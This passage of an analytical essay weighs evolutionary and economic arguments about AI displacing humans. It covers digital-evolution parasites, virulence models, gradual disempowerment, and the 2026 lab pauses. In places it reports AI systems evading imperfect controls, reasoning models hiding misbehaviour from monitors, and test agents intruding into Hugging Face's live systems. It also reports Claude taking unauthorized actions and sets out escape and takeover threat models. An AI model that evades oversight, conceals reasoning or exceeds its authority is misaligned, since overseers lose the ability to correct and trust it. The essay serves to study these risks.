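Rana and Singh would turn the distinction into a checklist. An assessor would ask whether a system can start copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, whether it can change them, whether rewards or markets favor some versions over others, and whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers or robots. A system could then move from breeding toward ecology one item at a time, without a single moment of escape.

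### Parasites in Tierra

The main evidence about open settings comes from digital evolution, in which small programs copy themselves inside a computer. The ecologist Tom Ray built a famous example, Tierra, more than 30 years ago. Each program was a short list of instructions that copied itself into free memory. Copying errors produced variants, and the programs competed for memory and processor time. Programs that used fewer resources to copy themselves left more copies, although Ray had not programmed the computer to prefer them.

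Shorter programs needed less computation to copy. Some variants became shorter by dropping their own copying instructions and using a neighbor's, which made them parasites. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by others that exploited their cooperation. A second platform, Avida, kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded it for solving logic problems. When researchers let hosts and parasites evolve together in Avida, the conflict repeatedly produced more complex abilities, as The Brighter Side of News recounts.

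These results support the claim that cheating can arise without intelligence or intention, but they do not suggest that any one type wins permanently. A Tierra parasite needs hosts to copy it, so it does worse as hosts become rare and cannot replace them all. Each new type also changed the conditions for the others, so the advantage kept shifting from one type to another.

Ray had also made memory and processor time scarce, so his programs had to compete for them. Because Tierra contained only programs, it can't show what would happen to people, who share electricity with software but do not live in a computer's memory.

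### "Sooner or later"

The boldest claim about humans appears in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. It argues that because humans and AI systems share resources, an efficient self-replicator "will sooner or later divert resources that are vital to our survival". TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* lists the resources as energy, computing power and data. Data is a weaker example than energy, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

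This argument requires only that an AI system's use of a resource outgrow what people can spare, which is a weaker version of the old premise that competition runs until one side has everything. Suppose people need 100 units of electricity a year and power stations produce 110, leaving 10 to spare. A self-replicating system that uses 1 unit and doubles its use every year exhausts the spare 10 after 3.3 years, then begins to take what people need. If the power stations add 20 units a year, the shortage begins after about 7.3 years, and if their output also doubles every year, there is never a shortage.

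So the claim doesn't depend on unlimited time or an equilibrium. Exponential growth overtakes steady growth within a finite period, and people would be in trouble long before the system had taken everything. But "sooner or later" is right only if the doubling continues until the shortage starts, and replicators usually hit some other limit first. Bacteria can double in less than an hour, yet no species of bacteria has buried the planet. A runaway AI might run out of chips, money, or computers whose owners have not noticed it.

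The claim also doesn't depend on a single shared resource limiting both sides, as the competitive exclusion principle does. It would be enough for AI to take too much of any one thing people cannot do without. Harm is possible even with no shared resource. Müller and colleagues mention cyanobacteria, which released oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to microbes that had evolved without it. Those microbes lost most of their range but did not disappear, and their relatives survive today in mud and in animals' guts.

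### How fast AI lineages could adapt

How long "later" is depends partly on how fast AI lineages adapt. Müller and colleagues expect them to adapt much faster than organisms, because AI systems can pass on what they have learned and redesign themselves without waiting for a chance mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from quite different bacteria. A language model could likewise identify abilities it lacks and search for code that supplies them.

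Lo and Zhao put some mathematics behind this expectation in their paper on adaptation. In their model the environment takes one of two states in each generation, and each state rewards a different action. Individuals that choose the other action leave no offspring. If the first state occurs with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose the first action. A lineage in which the fraction is f instead loses, on average,

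p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

in logarithmic growth per generation. Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while most of the population stays at f = 0.5. The loss is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37, so a lineage with the new best behavior grows about 44% faster per generation. If it starts as one individual in a million, it needs about 38 generations to reach half the population. If it starts as one in a trillion, it needs about 75. If no such individual exists, selection alone never gets there.

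When offspring inherit what their parents learned, this dependence on rare individuals disappears, because every individual can move toward the best behavior. Agents that learn effectively adapt even faster if they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. Each extra variant helps less, however. At best, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10 to 100. On hard problems, the benefit approaches a ceiling.

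Fast adaptation strengthens the claim that AI lineages could settle into whatever behavior is advantageous before laws or power grids have changed. But people who use AI to find and delete runaway systems can use the same methods, and if they do, the lineages' environment will also change quickly.

### Can imperfect control work?

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns in a release that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape that control. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry agrees that attempts to stamp out feral AIs would favor the ones that are hardest to destroy.

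"Unless it is perfect" goes too far, because a population can die out before it adapts. Health workers eradicated smallpox, for example, without vaccinating everyone. Suppose a runaway AI system has 1,000 copies, and defenders delete them so quickly that each produces, on average, only half a new copy. The system produces about 1,000 more copies (500, then 250, and so on) before it disappears. If each new copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to evade the defenders, the chance that at least one can is about 0.1%. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, it is about 63%.

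The calculation also shows why Müller and colleagues worry more about AI than about microbes. A system that can reason about how the defenders work might get around them far more often than one time in a million. But that would be due much more to its ability than to the defenders' imperfection.

In Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution, penalties for self-directed behavior favor real compliance only within a certain range. Penalties below that range don't deter self-directed systems. When penalties are above it and evaluators make mistakes, systems can gain more by fooling or avoiding the evaluators than by complying. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

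### The exchange in July

Boudry's *PNAS* commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but calls Müller and colleagues' view of how close it is "overstated". They open their reply with the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think society could collapse, they want policy to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution also does harm. His example is opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels that pollute the air and kill people. He is open to a narrower rule for true catastrophes, so the two sides still disagree about how likely one is.

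Müller and colleagues also argue that even breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by what they do rather than how they work inside, and tests of behavior can miss rare disasters. Boudry again answers that breeders long managed without knowing about genes. Lo and Zhao's adaptation model somewhat supports the worry. If the test measures something slightly different from what people want, systems that search harder reach the wrong behavior sooner, while their scores keep improving. Dog breeders, by contrast, had months between litters to notice a flaw in what they were selecting for.

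The two sides' arguments about deception partly address different questions. Boudry says deception in biology benefits the deceiver, whereas a language model gains nothing by misleading anyone, because its spread does not depend on whether the deception works. He thinks current models only imitate deceptive people in their training data. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over humans whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry's claim also seems too strong because Hendrycks's point about concealment applies here. A model that fools its testers spreads further than one they catch.

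The authors say that the self-copying researchers have observed in current models is not yet evolution but could make an ecosystem possible. To produce a lineage, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences, and keep running on machines that people pay for and maintain. Still, keeping AI in closed test environments has proved difficult. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI test in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

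In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection in wild animals, while people have bred AI for its entire history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that scientists knew the routes by which such diseases reach humans, and that governments could have regulated those routes better. Boudry's objection is still useful, but it should consider how many generations a lineage goes through and how much each one can change, rather than count years.

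### Do parasites spare their hosts?

Boudry thinks that even feral AIs would not end the world. He observes that parasites "rarely drive their hosts to extinction" and that viruses often become less lethal over time. The reassuring side can assume that nature tends toward balance, just as the alarming side can assume that a winner takes everything. Ecologists have also given up the idea that nature tends toward balance.

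Myxoma virus is the usual example of a disease that became milder. Scientists released it in Australia in 1950 to kill rabbits, and at first it killed nearly every rabbit it infected. Within a few years less deadly strains had become common, because mosquitoes spread the virus and have more chances to bite a rabbit that takes longer to die. But these strains still killed most rabbits that had no resistance, and as wild rabbits evolved resistance, some later strains became more dangerous again.

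Biologists once expected parasites to evolve toward harmlessness, on the theory that a parasite gains nothing by killing its host. In 1982 the epidemiologist Roy Anderson and the ecologist Robert May used myxoma to argue that the outcome depends on a trade-off. In a simple version of their model, one infected animal causes

R = β / (μ + α + γ)

new infections, where β is the number of animals it infects per day, α is the daily rate at which the disease kills, μ is the rate of death from other causes, and γ is the rate of recovery. A deadlier strain may infect more animals per day, because it produces more virus, but it has fewer days to do so. Selection favors the strain with the highest R, however many hosts that strain kills.

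The table compares three invented strains, with μ + γ set at 0.02 per day. The last column shows the results if a dead host stays infectious for another 20 days.

| Strain | Infections per day (β) | Death rate from disease (α) | Hosts killed by disease | New infections (R) | R if the dead stay infectious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.06 | 0.005 | 20% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Intermediate | 0.24 | 0.04 | 67% | 4.0 | 7.2 |
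| Severe | 0.35 | 0.12 | 86% | 2.5 | 8.5 |

The intermediate strain wins under ordinary conditions, and it kills two-thirds of the animals it infects. If dead animals stay infectious, the severe strain wins. Selection limits how deadly a parasite becomes only to the extent that the host's death harms the parasite.

The amphibian chytrid fungus is a parasite that can wipe out one host species because it can survive in others. It infects the skin of frogs and salamanders, and some species carry it without becoming very ill, so it can persist in a pond while a more vulnerable species there dies out. In 2019 the ecologist Ben Scheele and colleagues linked the fungus to declines in hundreds of amphibian species and to dozens of presumed extinctions. Other biologists have questioned the evidence for many of the species on that list, but few doubt that the fungus has caused extinctions. Boudry can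 still say that parasites rarely do this, since most are unlike chytrid, but the exceptions are parasites that can live somewhere else.

It matters, then, whether an AI system would be worse off if people became poor, powerless or few. Today it would be, because people build the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centers. Boudry's reassurance is reasonable while that lasts, but it would fail for an AI that could survive on business from other customers, including other AIs, as the fungus survives on other frogs.

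Lo and Zhao's coevolution model suggests several ways the dependence could fade. Selection favors helpful AI only if people accurately direct their help to the systems that have helped them and AI lineages recover poorly from failures on their own. A lineage can invest in recovering by itself. Even if it doesn't, a growing AI population spreads limited human help more thinly, so each system gains less by earning it. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and, if everyone shares the benefits, those who leave it to others do better. Even when selection favors some helpfulness, the amount may be too small to prevent human decline.

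### Arms races and permanent victory

Boudry's other reassurance is that arms races "rarely end in the permanent victory of one party over another". He considers computer viruses the closest thing we have to feral AIs. Virus writers have fought security companies for decades, and some viruses rewrite their own code, yet defenders have caught up each time before every computer was infected. He expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt down feral ones. The exception, he says, would be an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he thinks very implausible.

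Some arms races do end. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only infectious disease humans have eradicated. He also mentions in a footnote that our ancestors drove several large mammals to extinction, and explains that a uniquely intelligent species with technology was competing against large, dumb animals. This exception is awkward for him because it is the case that people worried about superintelligent AI have in mind. He answers that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated AIs as well as with people. This is a real difference, since the mammoths had no allies, but his answer assumes that the domesticated AIs are about as capable as the feral ones and stay on our side.

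An arms race without a winner can still do harm. Rabbits survived myxoma as a species, but that didn't help the rabbits it killed. If feral AIs and their hunters fought for a century, humans would survive, but they might hand more and more decisions to the hunters. Boudry's argument is mainly about extinction and doesn't cover the loss of control.

A broader version of the reassurance, from the Effective Altruism Forum, is that relations between species mostly settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. This is probably true of random pairs of species, since most never meet, but it tells us little about a pair that needs the same electricity. Counting relations among living species also leaves out those that ended when one species wiped out the other. The claim that relations "settle" relies on the equilibrium assumption again, this time to reassure.

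### A major transition, or a merger

Müller and colleagues warn in their paper's subtitle of a "new major transition in evolution". In Szathmáry and Maynard Smith's theory, a major transition is a rare change in how living things store information or in what counts as an individual, as when single cells joined to form animals. Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be another, which they call "Life 2.0". But according to The Brighter Side of News, they name two thresholds that AI has not crossed: it does not maintain itself, and the rules for deploying it still limit open-ended evolution.

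The theory that life went through major transitions, from molecules to cells to societies, does not require a destination, even if listing them makes AI look like the next step. Most lineages never went through the later transitions, and bacteria still thrive without them. A new transition would therefore not by itself mean that humans disappear, and Szathmáry's warning that AI will "replace or at least dominate humans" needs separate support. Steels calls it inevitable that AI development will tap into the power of evolution, but this is a prediction about what developers will do and does not attribute a direction to evolution.

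The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has described a third possibility, in which humans and AI become parts of one individual. His *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Rainey and Michael Hochberg then argued in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing interdependence could produce such a unit, though they call the idea speculative. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* lists some of what they see as early signs. AI systems already influence whom people date and hire, people and AI shape each other through training and use, and people increasingly rely on AI to remember and decide things.

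Mitochondria are a biological precedent. They descend from free-living bacteria and now supply energy inside our cells. Cells pass their mitochondria on to their descendants, so a mitochondrion that ruins its cell usually ruins its own chance of being passed on. The same logic applies in the virulence model when a pathogen has almost no chance of infecting anyone else. Something similar could happen with AI if, say, each child received a copy of its parents' AI and some pairings of family and AI led to more children than others. The pairs would then meet Lewontin's conditions as units, because they would vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. But at present a company trains one model and rents it to millions of people at once, so whether a particular user has children makes no difference to how far the model spreads.

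In the future the institute describes, humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub. Humans would still exist, but they might have about as little control as mitochondria have in a cell. Selection among human-AI pairs would bring this about slowly. If one kind of pair had the 5% advantage from the earlier 184-year example, but per 25-year human generation, it would take about 4,600 years to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. Dependence on AI could spread much faster through habit and imitation.

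## Displacement through markets and institutions

AI systems might also displace humans without deceiving anyone or copying themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people's work. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, that dependence would fade, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

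### Why institutions serve people

In the United States, consumers account for around 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labor. People earn money by making things that other people buy, so companies have to respond to what people want. If AI took over the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make things for them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live well on dividends or benefits but decide very little, and a harsher one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities.

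Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd limit what a ruler can order. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and they tend to buy the loyalty of elites and give everyone else less say. A state that taxed AI profits and policed its streets with machines could depend on its citizens even less and give them even less say.

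Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas have needed living people to spread them. A belief that ruined every community that held it tended to die out with those communities. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep spreading such a belief without people, much as the chytrid fungus can wipe out one frog species while surviving on others.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions can't be relied on to keep each other in check, because fixing a problem in one often puts more strain on another. Suppose a government supports people who have lost their jobs. They regain an income but now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it later cuts the payments, they cannot threaten to withhold anything. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising for more of it.

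### Which steps need competition

Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers who resist replacing people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Hendrycks makes a similar claim about companies and countries that resist. Kulveit and colleagues use the claim to argue that firms that keep close human oversight lose to firms that don't, and that states that rely on people lose to states that rely on AI.

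Other steps would work even without rivals. A dictator with no foreign enemies would still want guards who cannot mutiny. Students who expect software to do accounting will train for something else, and the resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to buy the software. Someone may prefer an AI companion simply because it is patient.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, rather than against AI alone. If the human members mostly defer to the software, important work could drift away from human values even while people still hold the jobs.

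None of this requires the economy to reach equilibrium, but it does require a ratchet like the one in Hendrycks's argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this requirement explicit, saying that disempowerment is permanent only if people also permanently lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. It adds that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so dependence on AI alone would not make disempowerment permanent.

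Some versions of the argument assume an equilibrium. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that the system "converges to equilibrium" with humans keeping their votes while real power lies elsewhere. It describes a loop in which institutions bypass human judgment, so people get worse at judging, which makes bypassing them look more sensible. The loop gives a direction of change, but to show convergence, the paper would also have to show that nothing interrupts the loop.

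### Owners and objectors

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that people could lose their wages without losing their income, because they would still own the companies and the chips, and governments could tax anything that AIs earned. Competition doesn't obviously push people to give AIs property either, since an investor can let an AI manage a fortune without transferring ownership. The notes predict that wealth will end up with a small number of people, which is bad for everyone else but leaves some humans in charge.

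Another question in the notes is how the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies would lose power. There might be only dozens of them, and if their AIs were truthful, the leaders would see the danger coming and could make a deal. The guess in the notes is that all humans losing power, even though AIs do what people want, is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

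The objection works well against the claim that everyone will lose power, but less well against the claim that most people will. Shares and bank deposits are legal claims, worth something only while a state enforces them. A state that no longer needs most people has less reason to enforce their claims. Ownership can also become a formality if AIs make every decision and the owner cannot follow what they are doing.

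Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the scenario's feedback always makes things worse and that its society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people have historically fought over new technologies, and that such conflicts can redirect or reverse a trend. Expecting a dramatic change can itself set off a conflict before the change arrives.

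Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, and argue that AI weakens all of them. A strike achieves little at a company that can run without the strikers, but workers who organize before the company automates still have leverage. The scenario therefore depends on resistance coming too late or failing. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear this, but they don't show that it will happen.

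### Does competition remove the holdouts?

Economists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether markets eliminate badly run firms. In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), Armen Alchian pointed out that managers usually cannot know which decision will earn the most. He argued that the market selects among firms anyway, because those that make a profit survive, whether through skill or luck. On his account, a firm needs only a positive profit, not the highest possible one, and competes only with existing rivals.

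Milton Friedman went further in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953). He argued that firms that happen to act as profit-maximizers would will prosper and expand while the rest lose resources, so economists can treat businesses as if they maximized profits. The claim that resisters will be displaced is close to Friedman's version, whereas Alchian's leaves room for a firm that keeps its human staff and earns a little less.

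Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that selection can spread good behavior only if firms keep repeating it. If a firm makes a good decision by luck and grows, it may make a bad one next year on a larger scale. Richard Nelson and Winter built *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) around routines, the habits a firm keeps from year to year. Selection among routines takes time, and markets may change before it finishes. Firms whose routines would do best in a settled market may also go bankrupt before the market settles.

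Competition could easily eliminate firms that adopt AI too early. Suppose full automation will be the cheapest way to run an insurance company in ten years, but currently causes expensive mistakes. The insurers that automate first might fail and leave the market to more cautious ones. This would delay automation but not prevent it, because the cautious insurers could still automate once the technology improved.

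Real markets, unlike simulated markets of AI agents, have decades of records, which show large differences in productivity between competitors. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey, "What Determines Productivity?", reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

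These snapshots do not show that the same plants lag for decades. Studies that follow plants over time find that, on average, 60% to 80% of a plant's productivity gap remains a year later. If the gap kept shrinking at that rate, 8% to 33% would remain after five years. Some of this apparent catching up is probably measurement error, but many lagging plants seem to improve before competition forces them to close.

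Others survive because rivals cannot reach their customers. Ready-mixed concrete hardens in the truck, so a plant competes only with others nearby, and Syverson found wider gaps in productivity where plants were sparse. Customers can also protect an inefficient producer by preferring it. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied American makers of nearly uniform goods such as concrete, coffee and ice, using data on both quantities and prices. Earlier studies had mostly used revenue, which mixes up how efficiently a plant produces with how much it can charge. Foster and her colleagues separated the two and found that efficiency and demand both helped plants survive, but demand mattered more. Markets select for profit, so a less efficient plant with loyal customers may outlast a more efficient one without them.

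A law firm or school with human staff could therefore last a long time if enough clients wanted human staff and would pay for them. The evidence is much less comforting for employees, because a firm that is losing ground can copy its rivals and lay people off within months. "Those who resist" will often do this long before the market would force them to close.

### Horses and engines

Human workers are often compared to the horses that engines replaced. The history of that replacement shows how long an advantage had to last to remove most of a working population. At first, engines did not reduce the number of horses. American censuses counted about 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840, when railroads were beginning to spread, and more than 21 million in 1900. Trains carried goods between towns, but horses still had to haul them from the station. Then engines became small enough to do the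 hauling and plowing as well. The table gives approximate official figures for American farms.

| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.2 million | 1,000 |
| 1920 | 25.7 million | 246,000 |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 920,000 |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 4.7 million |

The number of animals fell by 88% in the 40 years after 1920. The decline sped up as horses became rarer, from about 3% a year in the 1920s and 1930s to 6% in the 1940s and 9% in the 1950s. Fewer horses meant cheaper hay, which in principle could have helped their numbers recover, but tractors kept improving, and blacksmiths and harness makers went out of business as their customers disappeared.

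Explaining this history doesn't require assuming a final equilibrium. A farmer who sold a team of horses in 1935 did so because a tractor was the better buy that year. Horses also didn't die out. The American Horse Council estimated that the country had about 7.2 million horses in 2017, though it counted differently. Most were used for riding, shows and racing, where tractors can't replace them.

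Unlike people, horses owned nothing and did not control their own breeding, so when they stopped being useful, their owners stopped breeding them. People who lose their jobs can still own land, vote and have children. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the loss of work but weak evidence about anything worse, unless people first lose their property and political rights.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

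Economists often answer the horse comparison with comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive worker can still find work if a more productive one has more valuable work to do. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce $100 worth of designs or answer 20 letters, while a person can produce $1 worth of designs or answer four letters. The machine is better at both jobs, but answering four letters takes it 12 minutes, enough time to produce $20 worth of designs. Its owner therefore gains by hiring the person to answer letters for anything less than $20 an hour.

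Now suppose machines become so plentiful that an hour of machine time costs only $10. Twelve minutes cost $2, so nobody will pay the person more than $2 an hour to answer letters. The person still has a comparative advantage and can find a job. But if food and rent cost the equivalent of $3 an hour, the job doesn't pay enough to live on. The economic historian Gregory Clark made the same point in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) when he wrote that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept working, but that it would not have paid for their feed.

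Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds this reasoning into a model of economic growth. In the model, either people or computers can do any kind of work, and computers need a certain amount of computing power (compute) for each kind. Some work, which might include producing energy, is a "bottleneck", and the economy needs more of it to keep growing. Other work, perhaps including live music, is "supplementary", and growth can continue without more of it. As compute becomes abundant, computers take on every kind of bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, because a fixed number of workers could not keep up with a growing economy. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

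For workers whose most demanding tasks computers also do, the wage converges to

W = A × C,

where C is the compute needed to do the worker's most demanding task and A is the value of what one more unit of compute produces. In the letter example, C is 12 minutes of machine time and A is $10 an hour, which gives $2. Workers in fully human jobs earn even less than the compute that would replace them, because otherwise someone would automate the job.

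Restrepo is more optimistic about wages than this might suggest. If compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages never fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy their labor must be worth at least that much. The argument fails if production also needs something like land, because workers in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Horses had this problem, since their pasture could grow food for people. Restrepo replies that advanced AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own these resources and would collect the rent, but people who own none would not receive any.

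Even if wages rise, labor's share of national income goes to zero, because compute keeps growing and the human population doesn't. The share can be no larger than the compute equivalent of all human work divided by the sum of that compute and the capacity of the economy's computers. Restrepo puts the present peak capacity of those computers at 10²¹ operations per second, and the equivalent of one person at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. The total for eight billion people is therefore far larger than the computers' capacity today. If compute doubled every year, the upper limit on labor's share would fall to 1% after about 20 to 30 years.

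The model assumes equilibrium more openly than Kulveit and colleagues do. At every date, the economy allocates workers and computers to maximize output, and pays each of them the value of what one more unit would add. No firm lags behind, no union bargains for more, and no law reserves jobs for people. The main results describe what happens as time goes to infinity. Computing power grows forever, while the compute needed for each kind of work settles at a fixed level and the number of workers and the uses of their work stay the same. Wages and shares eventually settle, although output never does. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise the model's account of production as simple and general. Its treatment of institutions is less general, and much of the dispute about disempowerment is about institutions.

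Some of its results apply well before the limit. If computing power is plentiful and the obstacle is finding the right algorithm, workers with a particular skill can earn high wages until AI masters the last of their tasks. Their pay then drops suddenly, even if the rest of the economy never gets near the limit.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down in the second half of 2026, although leading AI companies should be reluctant to do so if anyone who slows down is put at a competitive disadvantage.

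OpenAI was the first to pause, stopping some training of its newest models for two weeks in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the intrusion into Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking. The company was already behind its main rival, Anthropic, in revenue. Liu Xiaojie's *Slamming on the Brakes* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion for OpenAI and more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and says that some investors were disappointed.

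Anthropic paused some training around the start of September, after Claude took unauthorized actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Axios also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases or offering new models to selected partners first, though neither was stopping. By mid-September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested at a staff meeting that OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that getting the rivals to agree may be difficult.

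On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

These events count against the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. They also support Jedlička's argument, because alarm about AI produced opposing pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry credited the earlier pauses to a letter from AI company employees calling for a slower pace.

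But these pauses are a weak test of whether a company can survive slowing down. They were short, and neither company stopped selling its existing models. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI had so little spare computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company turning customers away can delay its next product a little without much harm. The two rivals also slowed down at around the same time, so neither had much chance to get ahead while the other paused.

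A pause also does less harm to a company than a lasting handicap. If two companies have equal sales that double every year, and one stops growing for six weeks before resuming its old rate, its share of their combined sales falls from 50% to about 48% and stays there. If it instead grows by 90% a year while its rival keeps doubling, its share falls to about 37% after ten years and keeps falling. Monitoring is closer to the second case. Liu reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. If rivals never paid for similar checks, that expense would be a better test of the claim than any pause so far.

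The comparison assumes that a company can return to its old growth rate. It might not if each model helps build the next, or if customers who leave don't come back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI also says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt its competitive position. It argues that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, and it wants common rules to prevent this.

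Caution can also bring advantages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract talented recruits, and rivals copy those practices to compete for the same people. A company whose models break into other companies' systems may also lose customers or face lawsuits, so some of the pauses may have been good business. Liu notes the more cynical suggestion that a safety pause is an excuse for a training run that went badly, and outsiders cannot easily tell such a pause from a genuine one.

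Anthropic and OpenAI can also slow down far more easily than most of the firms that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, because they build the technology and have few close rivals. A call center that keeps its human staff while dozens of competitors automate has no comparable lead to protect it, and its customers may not care whether a person answers the phone.

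## Machine succession as the destination of evolution

Anthropic and OpenAI can pause for a few weeks, but some writers regard machines as the next stage of evolution and so think no pause will matter in the end. Hendrycks thinks such writers confuse evolution with progress. These writers predict that machines will succeed humans, explain how this will happen, and approve of the result. Someone could hold one of these views without the others, for example by expecting succession but dreading it, or by hoping for it but doubting that it will come.

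*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that ideas favoring letting AIs succeed humanity have gradually gained momentum. It warns that such an ideology might persuade people to let AIs set humanity's goals. Believing that evolution leads to machine succession could then help bring that succession about, even if evolution has no destination.

### Butler's letter

Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He asked what sort of creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building it themselves.

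Butler thought machines evolve through selection by people. He wrote that usefulness to man does among machines what natural selection does among animals and plants. Watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and he thought clocks might one day go extinct. It isn't obvious why machines that people select for usefulness would end up in charge. Butler's answer was that more people every day were spending their lives tending them. But he thought machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people to build and repair them. He also saw that this dependence might change, because people had every reason to develop machines that could reproduce.

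The teleological part of Butler's letter is a sequence in which plants developed from minerals, animals came after plants, and a mechanical kingdom has now followed. Butler asked what "the end of this mighty movement" would be, as if the sequence must have one. He didn't approve of the outcome, or at least not consistently. Butler, who was at least partly joking, praised the machines as "glorious creatures" without envy or greed, then called for people to destroy every one of them at once.

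### Moravec and Schmidhuber

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a more serious prediction in *Mind Children* (1988). "Sooner or later", he wrote, machines will maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, completing a "genetic takeover". The phrase comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began with clay crystals and that organic molecules later replaced them. Moravec compared human biology to the clay. He argued that culture still needs people to carry it, but that machines carry more of it each year.

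This account gives a cause, which readers can check by looking at what machines still need people for. It doesn't explain why a culture that no longer needs people would push them aside rather than coexist with them. Moravec bases his approval on a comparison with families, in which the machines are our children. He expected us to benefit from their work for a time and then fade away like aged parents. None of this requires evolution to have a goal.

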